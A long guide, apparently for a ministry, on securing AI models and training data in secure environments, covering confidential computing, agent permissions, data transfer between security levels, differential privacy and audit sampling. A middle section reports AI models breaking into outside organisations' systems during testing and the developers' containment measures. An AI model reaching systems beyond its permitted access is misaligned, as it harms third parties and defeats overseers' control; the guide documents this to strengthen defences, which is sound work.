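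RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on what can leave the environment. Some thought the limits would be an extremely useful defence and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously harm it. Both groups could be right about different models, since a text model with a terabyte of weights and a mapping model with 200 MB have almost opposite needs.

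For a small model, the ministry should concentrate on limiting who can open the weights file. It can also block all outgoing connections except to a short list of approved addresses and set an alarm for any program that reads the whole file. In a rented cloud like project B's, these controls are software settings, so an intruder with an administrator's account could change them. A second person should therefore have to approve any change.

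### Hardware-protected computing

Encryption can protect a model on a disk or a network cable, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights in order to use them. Anyone who controls that computer, such as a cloud provider's administrator, could then copy them from its memory. Hardware-protected computing, usually called confidential computing, is meant to close this gap. It works in four steps:

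1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that other programs can't read, including the operating system.
2. It measures the software loaded there and signs the result with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed report is called an attestation.
3. The agency's key server checks the report. If the chip is genuine and the software is the approved version, the server releases the key to the weights.
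4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and encrypts anything that leaves.

For project B, this would make the agency less dependent on its cloud provider's staff. The Justice Department learned from journalists that engineers in China were servicing its cloud. It would have had less reason to worry if those engineers had been unable to read the data in memory.

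RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though in mid-2024 RAND judged it too immature for full production use. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what mattered most in AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a dedicated tamper-proof device for holding weights, which has yet to be designed, ranked eighth.

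Current chips have security limits. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips rely on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a flaw there could undermine both. Manufacturers also don't promise that their products will withstand physical attacks. That may be acceptable in a guarded data centre, but less so on a university server that visitors can reach. Better chips will take years because manufacturers have to include the security features at the design stage.

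Hardware protection also doesn't restrict what approved people and programs do. An engineer with permission to print claimants' records can still print them, and a poisoned model works the same way inside the protected area as outside it.

### Encrypting stored weights and data

Encryption at rest keeps files scrambled on the disk until a program with the right key opens them. It protects the data on a lost laptop, a stolen backup or a discarded drive. It does not stop an intruder who has logged in as someone with access, because the system decrypts the files for that account. The keys should therefore be in a separate key management system that records each use, not in the code notebook that opens the data.

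Encryption that is secure today may not stay secure. Researchers may find a weakness in the method, or attackers may get much more powerful computers.

Disk encryption mostly uses ciphers in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. Many systems protect that key with public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt data but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods in wide use today, which would expose the disk's key even if the disk's cipher remained secure. The newer American post-quantum standards replace those methods with ones designed to withstand such a computer.

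The main danger for stored material is that someone copies an encrypted file now and decrypts it years later. Re-encrypting the original with a better method does not protect a copy that has already been taken. The ministry should therefore start with the information that will stay sensitive longest. Project B's model will be out of date in a few years, but claimants' medical evidence and the names of project C's sources could do harm for decades.

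An attacker who could forge a supplier's digital signature could get a malicious update past the signature check at intake. The inventory should record which encryption and signature methods each project uses and which supplier can replace them. Without that record, a ministry told to replace one algorithm would have to search every system for it.

### AI agents as users of the environment

For security purposes, an AI agent is a user of the environment, and one that works very fast and may follow instructions hidden in a document. A model under test needs the same treatment, because nobody yet knows what it will do. The rules are mostly those for a new contractor:

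- Each agent has its own account, so the logs show whether the agent or an engineer did something.
- It can reach only the files and tools its current task needs, and its credentials expire when the task ends.
- It has no live internet access by default. Staff bring in outside material through the intake procedure.
- It can't edit or delete the logs of its own activity.
- A person approves actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or copying weights.
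- Staff can stop it from outside its environment, and they practise doing so.

Engineers often break the first two rules by running an agent under their own account to avoid spending an afternoon setting up permissions. The agent can then do anything the engineer can. Gekker and colleagues' interviewees ranked better ways to manage agents' permissions third in importance, above confidential computing. One of the paper's 12 authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, a conflict of interest disclosed in the paper.

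In 2026, models at two leading AI companies gained access to outside systems during testing. In July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into servers belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an evaluation. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had got into the systems of three other organisations since April (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Two of the three told Anthropic they had not noticed the intrusions.

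The Anthropic models were doing security exercises in what should have been a sealed environment. ANI's *Anthropic AI Breaches 3 Firms in Cyber Test* (2026) reports that internet access had stayed on because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner on the tests. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic called the incidents operational failures rather than failures of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as intended. That distinction matters for training the models, but in either case the remedy for those running the test environment is to check that it is sealed before the test starts.

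Anthropic found these three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, or about one for every 47,000. A ministry can't use that rate to predict how often its own tests would go wrong, because the rate depends on how many of the runs had a way out of the test environment. Checking a sample of runs is not enough, since someone who examined 1,000 of these at random would probably have found nothing.

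In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents read public information, and that OpenAI found no use of SEC accounts and no changes to SEC data. Transluce, an independent research lab, found that agents, apparently from OpenAI, had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. The department found no sign that the attempt had any effect.

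Transluce also found unexpected activity on other federal sites and on sites in five states, some of which it couldn't clearly trace to OpenAI. These cases were much less serious than the break-ins, but it took an outside group to find some of them. A ministry should therefore check its own logs for visits by other people's agents rather than wait for a developer to notify it.

### What the companies changed

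Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations and contacted the organisations affected. OpenAI made broader changes, which its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. It halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and let each one resume only after a review. It isolated the runs more strictly, so that a single failure would not give a model internet access. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back permanent access rights and improved its logs.

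These measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Later that month the company announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). It now also monitors all internal model use that involves tools, because isolation alone had not contained the models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

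OpenAI has also built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report. The servers that run the models enforce the order, so research teams don't have to build their own off switches. If the central system fails, output from frontier research jobs stops.

Good monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring used about 20% as much as the activity being monitored. A ministry with a few agents could use simpler checks, but it would need to decide how quickly someone must act. OpenAI's August procedure set a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff could not rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the run.

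If project B copied those times and an agent began sending data out, a 1 Gbit/s connection could carry 450 GB in one hour, far more than the agency's model and all its records. Even at 1 Mbit/s, 450 MB could leave, which is enough for a 200 MB model or for a million claimants' records of 450 bytes each. If the system automatically stopped the agent within 35 seconds, only about 4 MB would leave at the slower speed, or roughly 10,000 records. That would still be a serious breach, so a fast stop can't replace a closed network. But the smaller loss is a strong reason to let the system pause an agent first and have staff decide afterwards whether it was a false alarm. OpenAI now pauses runs automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the live internet.

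OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes written safety documentation before any frontier training run continues. One page would be enough for a ministry's agent. It should list what the agent can access, who monitors it, who can stop it, and the date someone last tested the stop button and timed the shutdown.

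## Moving data and models between security levels

A ministry sometimes has good reasons to move a model between networks with different security levels. Project C's analysts might want the university's flood model in their classified enclave. Moving it up to that better protected network could bring in something harmful with it. Project B's team might want to publish its model so that outsiders can check whether it treats claimants fairly, but moving it down to the open internet could expose claimants' secrets.

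### Two rules that pull in opposite directions

In the 1970s, David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed formal rules for moving data between security levels, to protect secrets at the US Department of Defense. Every file has a level and every user has a clearance. Users may not read files above their own level ("no reading up") or write to files below it ("no writing down"). The ban on writing down stops an analyst, or a malicious program running under the analyst's account, from copying a secret into a file that less trusted people can open.

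Kenneth Biba's 1977 model protects integrity rather than confidentiality. It ranks files and users by how reliable they are. Users may not read files ranked below them ("no reading down"), because a less reliable file could corrupt their work, and they may not write to files ranked above them ("no writing up").

| | A user may read | A user may write to |
|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | Files at or below the user's level | Files at or above the user's level |
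| Biba (integrity) | Files at or above the user's level | Files at or below the user's level |

If a system applied both Bell–LaPadula and Biba with a single set of levels, nothing could move between levels. Bell–LaPadula lets users read files only at or below their own level, and Biba only at or above it, so users could read files only at their own level. The same limit would apply to writing. A practical system therefore gives each file separate labels for secrecy and integrity, and lets a few trusted people and programs change a label after a check.

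The flood model has a low secrecy label, so Bell–LaPadula lets project C's analysts bring it in. Its integrity label is also low because students and outside software have been able to alter it. Biba therefore forbids the analysts to rely on the model until someone inspects it and raises its integrity label.

A loss of integrity can later cause a loss of secrecy. A tampered model in an enclave with no outgoing connection can't send anything out by itself, but it could hide fragments of an intelligence report in tiny variations in a map's colours. If staff later released the map, the fragments would leave with it.

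Rules that protect only secrecy also tend to raise files to higher security levels. Under the "high-water mark" rule, which Clark Weissman introduced in 1969, a file takes on the highest level of anything the user has open. An analyst who looks at a public flood map while writing a secret report makes the map secret, although its contents haven't changed. Over time most files end up at the top level, and the labels no longer help anyone decide what needs protection.

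### Moving a model up

The owner of the receiving environment should decide whether to approve an upward transfer, because that environment bears the risk. For the flood model, that is the official responsible for project C's enclave. The university can confirm which version it is sending, but it shouldn't decide whether the enclave can trust the model.

Staff first run the intake checks on the model in a holding area outside the enclave. They then transfer it in on approved media or through a one-way link, often called a data diode. In a typical optical design, only the sending side has a light source and only the receiving side has a sensor, so data can't flow backwards through the link, whatever software an attacker installs.

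The receiving side can't report that a file arrived damaged, so the sender usually adds spare data for repairing errors or sends the file more than once. Staff inside compare the file's hash with the one recorded outside.

A one-way link into the enclave enforces Bell–LaPadula's rule but doesn't protect against a malicious file. The analysts should therefore first run the flood model in a confined part of the enclave, where it can read only the images it needs and can't change other users' files. Its maps should keep a low integrity label until someone has compared many of them with known floods. Even then, the model should have only the access its task requires, because ordinary tests can miss a backdoor.

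The university should keep its original copy, which it can continue to improve and share. If project C's analysts fine-tune their copy on intelligence reports, that version has to stay in the enclave.

### Moving files down

A downward transfer needs the consent of whoever owns the sensitive information, and of every owner if there are several. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. The requester names the exact file, the recipient and the purpose, and explains why something less revealing wouldn't do.
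2. The data's owner decides whether that information may go to the lower level at all.
3. A reviewer from outside the project examines the file.
4. Staff convert it to the simplest format that serves the purpose, which removes comments, earlier drafts and hidden fields.
5. A second person approves the transfer, and the file crosses through a cross-domain system or on new media.
6. Staff keep a copy of exactly what left, so that they can trace a later leak.

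A cross-domain system sits between two networks and passes only files that meet written rules. It typically unpacks a file, checks each part against a permitted format, builds a clean copy and searches for classification markings. It may also hold the file until a person approves it. It can work in either direction and works best on simple data. For example, if project C sends flood warnings to a rescue service, the system can check that each warning contains a place, a time and a water depth within a plausible range, and nothing else.

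Free text is harder to check because someone can paraphrase a secret without using any of the words on the filter's list. A file of weights is harder still, because the system can confirm that it contains the right number of values in the right format but can't determine what information could be extracted from them.

An insider could even hide data in a model's weights. Changing the last binary digit of each weight usually has little effect on how the model performs. In a model with 7 billion parameters, those digits could hold 7 billion bits, or 875 MB, which is enough for about 1.9 million claimants' records of 450 bytes each. Staff can destroy data hidden this way by overwriting the last digits with random ones before release, but that wouldn't remove what the model had learned from its training data.

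Information can also reach a lower security level without a file transfer. Many AI systems answer questions by looking up relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026), a commentary by Ron Wilcom of Clarity Business Solutions, describes an analyst who receives a summary of a document above their clearance. The summary is a leak even though the analyst never sees the document. Wilcom recommends keeping a single index for all levels, labelling every passage in it, and filtering passages by the user's clearance before any reach the model.

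Filtering before retrieval is sound, but using a single index is risky because one faulty filter could expose every level. Separate indexes cost more and duplicate data, but a fault in one exposes only that index. With either design, retrieving documents has an advantage over training a model on them, because staff can remove a document from an index in minutes but can't apply a clearance check to a single fact in a model's weights.

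### What a model can reveal about its training data

Before project B's model moves to a lower level, the agency has to know whether someone could recover claimants' information from it. Two kinds of attack are especially relevant. In membership inference, an attacker guesses from the model's behavior on a record whether that record was in the training data. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce the data, for example by giving it the start of a passage to continue.

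In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma language models for memorised training data. The Google researchers took about a million samples from the training data, gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage, and compared its next 50 with the original. They counted an identical continuation as exact memorisation and one that differed by no more than 10% as approximate memorisation. They found some memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model, though less in newer ones, and none in VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that they had trained with differential privacy.

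Finding nothing in a million samples is good evidence, but it leaves room for some memorisation. A standard statistical rule says that if a random sample of *n* cases contains no successes, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here is three in a million. The 13 trillion tokens of training data contain about 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so the test alone couldn't rule out some 390,000 memorised passages. This figure is rough because the researchers spread their samples evenly across sources. An attacker might also find prompts that work better than the opening of a passage.

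Membership tests have a similar limit. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If the agency runs it on 1,000 training records, it should expect one flag even from a model that reveals nothing. Two or three flags could easily be chance, so the agency might investigate only if there were four or more.

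Suppose the model actually exposes three claimants in every thousand, and the test catches all of them. The agency would expect about four flags in its sample, but about 43% of the time it would get three or fewer by chance and conclude that the model was safe. With a million claimants in the training data, about 3,000 people would be exposed.

Brännvall and colleagues argue that a privacy test, like any measuring instrument, needs to be validated on cases where the answer is known. One way is to add invented records, called canaries, to the training data and check whether the test finds them. If it misses canaries that the model has clearly memorised, its failure to find real claimants is weak evidence that their records are safe. The canaries should include unusual cases, such as a claimant with eleven children, because a model is more likely to retain the details of unusual people, and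 an average over all claimants can hide the higher risk to these few.

These tests are best run before release, while staff still have the original data and know which records the model learned from. Many secure environments delete data when a project ends, which is good practice but makes it impossible to repeat the comparison later.

### Differential privacy and what it costs

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described a very strict standard for systems that handle secrets, known as noninterference. People at the lower level must see exactly the same outputs whatever the secret inputs are. A model trained on secret data can't meet this standard if the training had any effect on its answers. Differential privacy is a looser version of the same idea, because it limits each person's influence instead of banning it. The full definition adds a second number, δ, to the privacy budget ε:

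P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D is the training data, and D′ is the same data with one person's record removed. M is the training process, which involves random choices, and S is any set of models it might produce. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the person's record has no effect on how likely each model is. As ε grows, the record can make some models much more likely than they would be without it, which gives an attacker something to detect.

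Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour's record was in project B's data. Studying the model can raise those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, ignoring δ. With ε = 2, that factor is about 7.4, so the estimate can rise to at most 88%. The same limit applies to any membership test.

| ε | Highest the attacker's 50% estimate can reach | Most training records a test can flag per 1,000, if it wrongly flags 1 outsider per 1,000 |
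|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 8 | 99.97% | Nearly all |

These upper bounds hold for any attacker, including one using methods not yet invented. Actual attacks usually fall well short of them. A model with a guarantee of ε = 8 can therefore reveal very little in practice, even though the guarantee itself provides almost no assurance of that.

The other number, δ, allows for rare failures and has to be tiny. A process that had a one-in-a-million chance of publishing each claimant's full record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001. With a million claimants, it would publish one full record on average.

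In ordinary training, a program calculates how each batch of examples should change the weights and applies that change. The private method that Sinha and colleagues used first limits how much any one example can change the weights, then adds random noise to the combined change. Large batches help because the useful part of the change grows with the batch while the noise doesn't. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 chips. A benefits agency with a million records would need half its data for one batch of that size, so it would probably have to accept more noise, a larger ε or a simpler model.

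VaultGemma has a differential privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. Meeting that guarantee considerably reduced its accuracy, as these percentage scores show. They compare VaultGemma with an ordinary Gemma of the same size and with GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
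| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Reasoning about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| Recalling trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that the private model, VaultGemma, is roughly five years behind ordinary ones. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older data and design of Gemma 2. But the especially large drop in trivia is consistent with the method's usual weakness with rare cases, since many trivia facts appear in only a few documents. For project B, the equivalent of such a fact would be a rare type of payment error.

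### What the guarantee leaves out

VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence separately, including repeated copies. The researchers' sampling could include a document up to seven times. With seven copies of a sequence, the effective ε could be as high as 7 × 2 = 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, which is no practical limit. A team that wants to protect people therefore needs to define the unit as a person. If project B holds 24 monthly payments for each claimant and protects each payment with ε = 2, the limit for each claimant could be as weak as ε = 48.

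The same problem makes differential privacy a poor fit for project C. If an informant's code name appears in 300 intelligence reports, removing any one report barely changes the model, so the model can learn the name without breaking the guarantee. Benefit records can be grouped by person, but a state secret may be spread over hundreds of documents, and nobody may know exactly which ones.

Differential privacy also does not hide patterns in the population. If project B's model learns that seasonal workers often receive the wrong payment, someone who knows that a neighbour is a seasonal worker can draw a conclusion about that neighbour, even if the neighbour has never made a claim.

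A team can also apply the method only during fine-tuning, which protects the fine-tuning data but not the data used to train the original model. That would be enough for a public model fine-tuned on claimants' records, but not for a model that another agency had already trained on tax files. The proof holds only if programmers implemented the method correctly, which is another reason to test with canaries.

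### How health researchers check models before release

Health researchers have dealt with this problem for longer than most government AI teams. Many of them analyse patient records in a secure data environment, also called a trusted research environment. They log in and work on the records there but can't download them. Anything they want to take out goes to an airlock, where staff check whether it could identify a patient.

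Airlock staff were used to checking tables and graphs. They can search a table for small counts, such as a single patient with a rare disease in one town, but nobody can check a model's weights that way. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that trusted research environments had no mature process or tools for checking models and relied partly on manual checks that were probably inadequate.

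The methods have improved since then. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) sets out measures that begin before a project starts. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, a set of free tools that attack a trained model in several ways and measure how much they recover. The tools can also warn researchers about risky settings before training, when the settings are still easy to change. Findata, the Finnish authority for the reuse of health data, asks applicants to complete a questionnaire that covers how they built the model, how they will use it and, among many other things, attack testing.

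A simple model may not need every test. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to release a formula with a handful of coefficients, based on data from several thousand patients. The formula performs almost as well on new patients as on those it was trained on, which suggests that it hasn't memorised individuals. They leave open whether such indirect evidence is enough on its own, but it is a sensible way to decide which models need closer examination.

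*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure with 28 statements across six phases, from design to release. Each statement specifies who must act and whether the action is essential or only desirable. The procedure sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. Its division of roles would have helped several of the defence projects audited in 2020, where nobody seemed sure who had to verify a safeguard.

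The form of release matters as much as the tests. Once the agency hands over weights, it can't take them back, and the recipient can study them indefinitely. With a query service, the agency keeps the weights, decides who may ask questions and can close the service if a new attack appears. A query service still doesn't give complete protection. Users can get around a limit on questions by opening several accounts, and Brännvall and colleagues note that some attacks succeed even when the service returns only a label such as "error" or "no error". The agency also can't recall answers it has already given.

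In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines that cover AI models. Under the draft, whether a model counts as anonymous would depend partly on who receives it and what else they know. The chance of identifying someone would have to be insignificant for every individual in the data. The draft calls for testing but sets no standard for how good a test has to be. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set acceptable values for ε.

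### The Foresight model

The best-known British case is Foresight, a model that predicts a patient's future illnesses from past medical events. Researchers trained it in NHS England's secure data environment on records of about 57 million people, with names and other direct identifiers removed. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the records contained more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided the computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

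NHS England kept both the data and the trained model inside the environment. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides from the researchers, adds that the model's predictions had to stay there too, under the same agreement as the records. In effect, the model and its outputs were held at the same security level as the training data. According to ZME Science, Luc Rocher, a data-privacy researcher at Oxford, supported strict NHS control because the detail that makes such records useful also makes them very hard to anonymise.

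The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners raised concerns about permission, saying they hadn't known that family doctors' data, collected for Covid-19 research, was being used to train Foresight. Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reports that NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) covered the pause on 4 June 2025.

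The project doesn't appear to have restarted. NHS England's page, last edited in July 2025, describes it as paused. medConfidential, a privacy campaign group that strongly opposes the project, reports in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the pause was still in force in 2026 and quotes a paper the researchers released that August. The researchers had trained several versions by the time of the pause but had not yet asked to take any results out of the environment. In November, medConfidential wrote in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that nobody had submitted the project for approval.

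None of these accounts describes a leak, so the environment seems to have worked. But checking what passes through an airlock doesn't establish whether people agreed to that use of their data. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson took a more promising approach in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*. They held workshops with researchers, data owners and the public before deciding how to assess models for release. A ministry should likewise get the data owner's written agreement to the training before it begins, rather than wait until someone asks to move the finished model.

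medConfidential also asks how the researchers could publicise Foresight's potential when no checked results had left the environment. This is a fair question, and it points to a cost of keeping a model locked away. Outsiders can't confirm that it works. The group's own answer is to do the testing inside and release only the findings, such as which patients benefit from a treatment.

### Whether to lower a model's grade

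The first argument for never giving a model a lower security level than its training data is that release is permanent while attacks keep improving. A model that withstands every test in 2026 may fail against an attack published in 2028. Test evidence is also weakest for the people it matters most for, unusual individuals whose details the model has retained. Finally, the team that wants to release the model often chooses the tests, so it has a reason to choose easy ones.

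An agency cannot fully remove a person's data from a model after publishing it. If a claimant asks the agency to erase her record, it can retrain its own copy without the record, but it cannot change copies that others have downloaded. Methods that make a model "unlearn" a person without full retraining need less computation, but their results are hard to verify. Removing some people's records can also leave other people's more exposed.

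A rule against ever lowering a model's grade would, like the high-water mark, cause models to accumulate at the top level whether or not they contained anything secret. Staff may ignore such a rule and move models out unofficially, without any testing. The rule would also apply equally to a formula with five coefficients and a language model with billions of weights, although the formula may reveal no more than a published table.

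Lowering a model's security level after testing is defensible when there is a reason to expect the model to pass. That reason could be that the model is very simple, or that it was trained with differential privacy, using a small ε and a privacy unit that matches what needs protecting. Without either, passing an attack test is weak grounds for a release that can't be undone. The data's owner makes the decision and should rely on tests run by people who don't benefit from the release.

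Project C's fine-tuned model meets neither condition, so it should keep its grade. If people outside the enclave need something similar, the ministry can train a new model from scratch on material they are allowed to see. It shouldn't train the new model on the old one's answers, because Draganov and colleagues found that hidden influences can pass between models through harmless-looking text.

### Project B's request to publish its model

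Suppose project B's team asks to put its model's weights on a public website so that researchers can check the model for bias. The team also hopes other agencies will reuse it. The model has 100 million parameters and was trained on a million claimants' records. With 100 parameters per claimant, it is far too complex to approve on documentation alone. The figures that follow are invented.

An independent tester validates a membership test on canaries, then applies it to 1,000 training records and 1,000 records the team left out of training. The test flags 12 of the training records and one of the others. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance. If the sample is representative, an attacker could identify roughly 11,000 of the million people as claimants. The data's owner refuses to release this version.

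The team retrains the model with differential privacy, using ε = 2 for each person, and leaves out claimants who are hiding from violent partners, since even a small risk is too much for them. The test now flags two training records, which is consistent with chance. The formal guarantee limits what a better attack could achieve. The model catches 60% of payment errors, down from 70%. The owner could reasonably approve it as far as claimants' privacy is concerned.

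Publishing the model could also help fraudsters, because differential privacy does nothing to stop a gang from testing invented claims on a downloaded copy. The team suggests publishing the differentially private version while the agency continues to run the more accurate one. But if the two models agree on 95% of claims, most claims that get past the published model will also get past the live one. Making them disagree more often would make the published version poor evidence of how the live system treats people.

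The owner therefore rejects public release of either version and approves three narrower arrangements:

- Outside researchers can test the live model inside the agency's environment, on records chosen to reveal bias. Staff check their results for personal information and for details that would help fraudsters, but can't block a finding because it is embarrassing.
- The agency publishes the model's error rates for different groups of claimants, leaving out groups small enough to identify someone.
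- Another benefits agency can have the private version if its environment meets the same security level and it agrees in writing not to pass the weights on.

The owner records the reasons, the test results and the date, and agrees to reconsider the request when the agency replaces the live model. Even then, the team would have to show that the old model no longer predicts which claims the new one will pass.

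## Checking that the controls work in every project

Another benefits agency can receive project B's private model only if its environment meets the same security level. As evidence, the agency might send project B's owner a written policy that requires a second login factor for every account. A page from its login system showing that the second factor is switched on would be better evidence. A failed attempt by the owner's tester to log in with only a correct password would be better still.

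Testing a machine shows what it actually does, while policies and settings record only what managers want and how someone configured the machine.

| Control | Written policy | Configured setting | Worked when tested | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second login factor | Every account needs one | The login system demands it | A tester with a correct password can't get in | An old account used by a program still accepts a password alone |
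| Screen lock | Screens lock after 15 minutes | Workstations have a 15-minute limit | An inspector waits and the screen locks | A long training job keeps the screen open |
| Backups | Staff back up data every night | The backup job is on the schedule | Staff restore a dataset and its hash matches | The files exist, but nobody can find the key to decrypt them |
| Removing access | Leavers lose access within a day | The account system follows the staff list | A leaver's account fails everywhere | The account still opens the contractor's labelling tool |
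| Blocking outgoing data | Data may go only to approved addresses | The firewall holds the list | A harmless test file doesn't get out, and an alarm sounds | The file leaves through an approved address |
| Stopping an AI agent | A named person can stop it | That person's account has the right permission | Staff stop the agent in a drill and time it | The agent stops, but a program it started keeps running |

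The US Treasury had monitoring tools when an employee sent unencrypted payment data to another agency. According to GovExec (2026), the department was slow to find the incident partly because it had not set up those tools to look for information going to other agencies. An assessor who checked only whether the tools were running would have missed the problem.

### The checking cycle

A fault that starts at a random moment goes unnoticed, on average, for half the time between two checks. It then stays open until someone repairs it. If checks come every T days and a repair takes R days, the average exposure in days is

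T/2 + R

If a project's security control is checked once a year and takes 30 days to repair, a failure lasts about seven months on average. With daily checks, it lasts about a month, nearly all of it repair time. Once checks are daily, cutting the repair time to a week helps far more than checking every minute.

The cycle starts when a small program on each machine automatically reports the machine's software versions, accounts and settings to a central system, which compares them with what the project's security level requires. DoD's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* suggests automatic checks as often as every hour, minute or second, and manual checks once a year.

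Inspectors then visit some of the environments. They try the doors, watch the screens and ask engineers to show where they keep their access keys. They should also pick a few accounts and ask why each person needs access. Some visits should be unannounced, because a team can tidy up for an inspection it expects.

Authorised testers attack the environment as an intruder would. They need written permission, agreed limits and a phone number to call if something breaks. DoD's criteria call for a qualified outside party to test both development and operational environments within 90 days and then every year. For project B, the testers should try to change a label, replace the weights file and copy the weights out. They can use invented records so the exercise doesn't expose real claimants.

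Drills test the staff. In a drill, project B's team might hear that the labelling contractor has lost a laptop, and have to work out which records were on it, who else holds them and whom to call at the contractor. Read-throughs and walk-throughs of a plan count as evidence under DoD's criteria, but they are weak evidence for a backup plan because they don't show whether files can be restored.

Every fault needs a named owner, a deadline and a retest by someone other than the person who repaired it. The ministry might allow hours for a flaw that attackers are already using, a week for a control that failed its test and a month for a missing document. DoD also tells teams to retest the model after a repair, in case the repair changed how it runs. The ministry will need enough staff to meet these deadlines. Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures* reports that a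 watchdog found the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, had failed to fix serious weaknesses promptly as it lost staff.

### How many environments to visit

Suppose a ministry has 300 environments, and 10% of them have an account that still accepts a password alone. If inspectors visited six environments at random, the chance that they would miss the fault is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

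To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, the ministry needs enough visits, n, to bring the chance of missing every case down to 5%:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

That means 29 visits. Rarer faults take many more.

| Share of environments with the fault | Chance that six visits miss it | Visits needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 9 |
| 10% | 53% | 29 |
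| 5% | 74% | 59 |
| 1% | 94% | 299 |

The formula assumes a large number of environments, so it overstates the work for a small ministry. If there are only 40 environments and four have the fault, 21 visits are enough. The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise the fault. If they recognise it 70% of the time, the ministry with 300 environments needs 42 visits instead of 29.

Managers can learn from a sample of visits that they have a problem, but they are unlikely to find every case that way. In the ministry with 300 environments, 29 visits would find about three of the 30 faulty ones and leave about 27 in use. Someone would still have to check the other 271 environments to find them.

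### What automatic checks add and what they miss

An automatic check can look at all 300 environments overnight. If the old accounts are visible to it, it finds all 30 cases, and sampling error disappears. But some faults are beyond its reach:

- A server missing from the inventory sends no report. The central system should treat silence from a listed machine as a failure, but it can't miss a machine it has never heard of.
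- No setting records a master key on a desk or two engineers sharing a password.
- If the ministry has given a project the wrong security level, the machines can pass every check against the wrong requirements.
- An intruder who controls a machine may be able to make it report healthy settings.

At each site they visit, inspectors should compare the central system's report with what they find, to judge how far to trust the automatic results. If the two disagree at three of 29 sites, inspectors should be somewhat suspicious of clean reports from the other 271.

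The collected results also need protection, because a list of every unfixed flaw in the ministry would be very useful to an attacker. Carroll (2026) raises this danger of combining vulnerability data in *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Project C should therefore keep its detailed results in its enclave and send the ministry only a count of overdue repairs.

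### Measures that show the weakest project

Suppose ten projects at the same security level each report the percentage of their required controls that passed a test. These figures are invented.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Projects 1 to 9 | 85% each | 95% each |
| Project 10 | 85% | 35% |
| Average | 85% | 89% |
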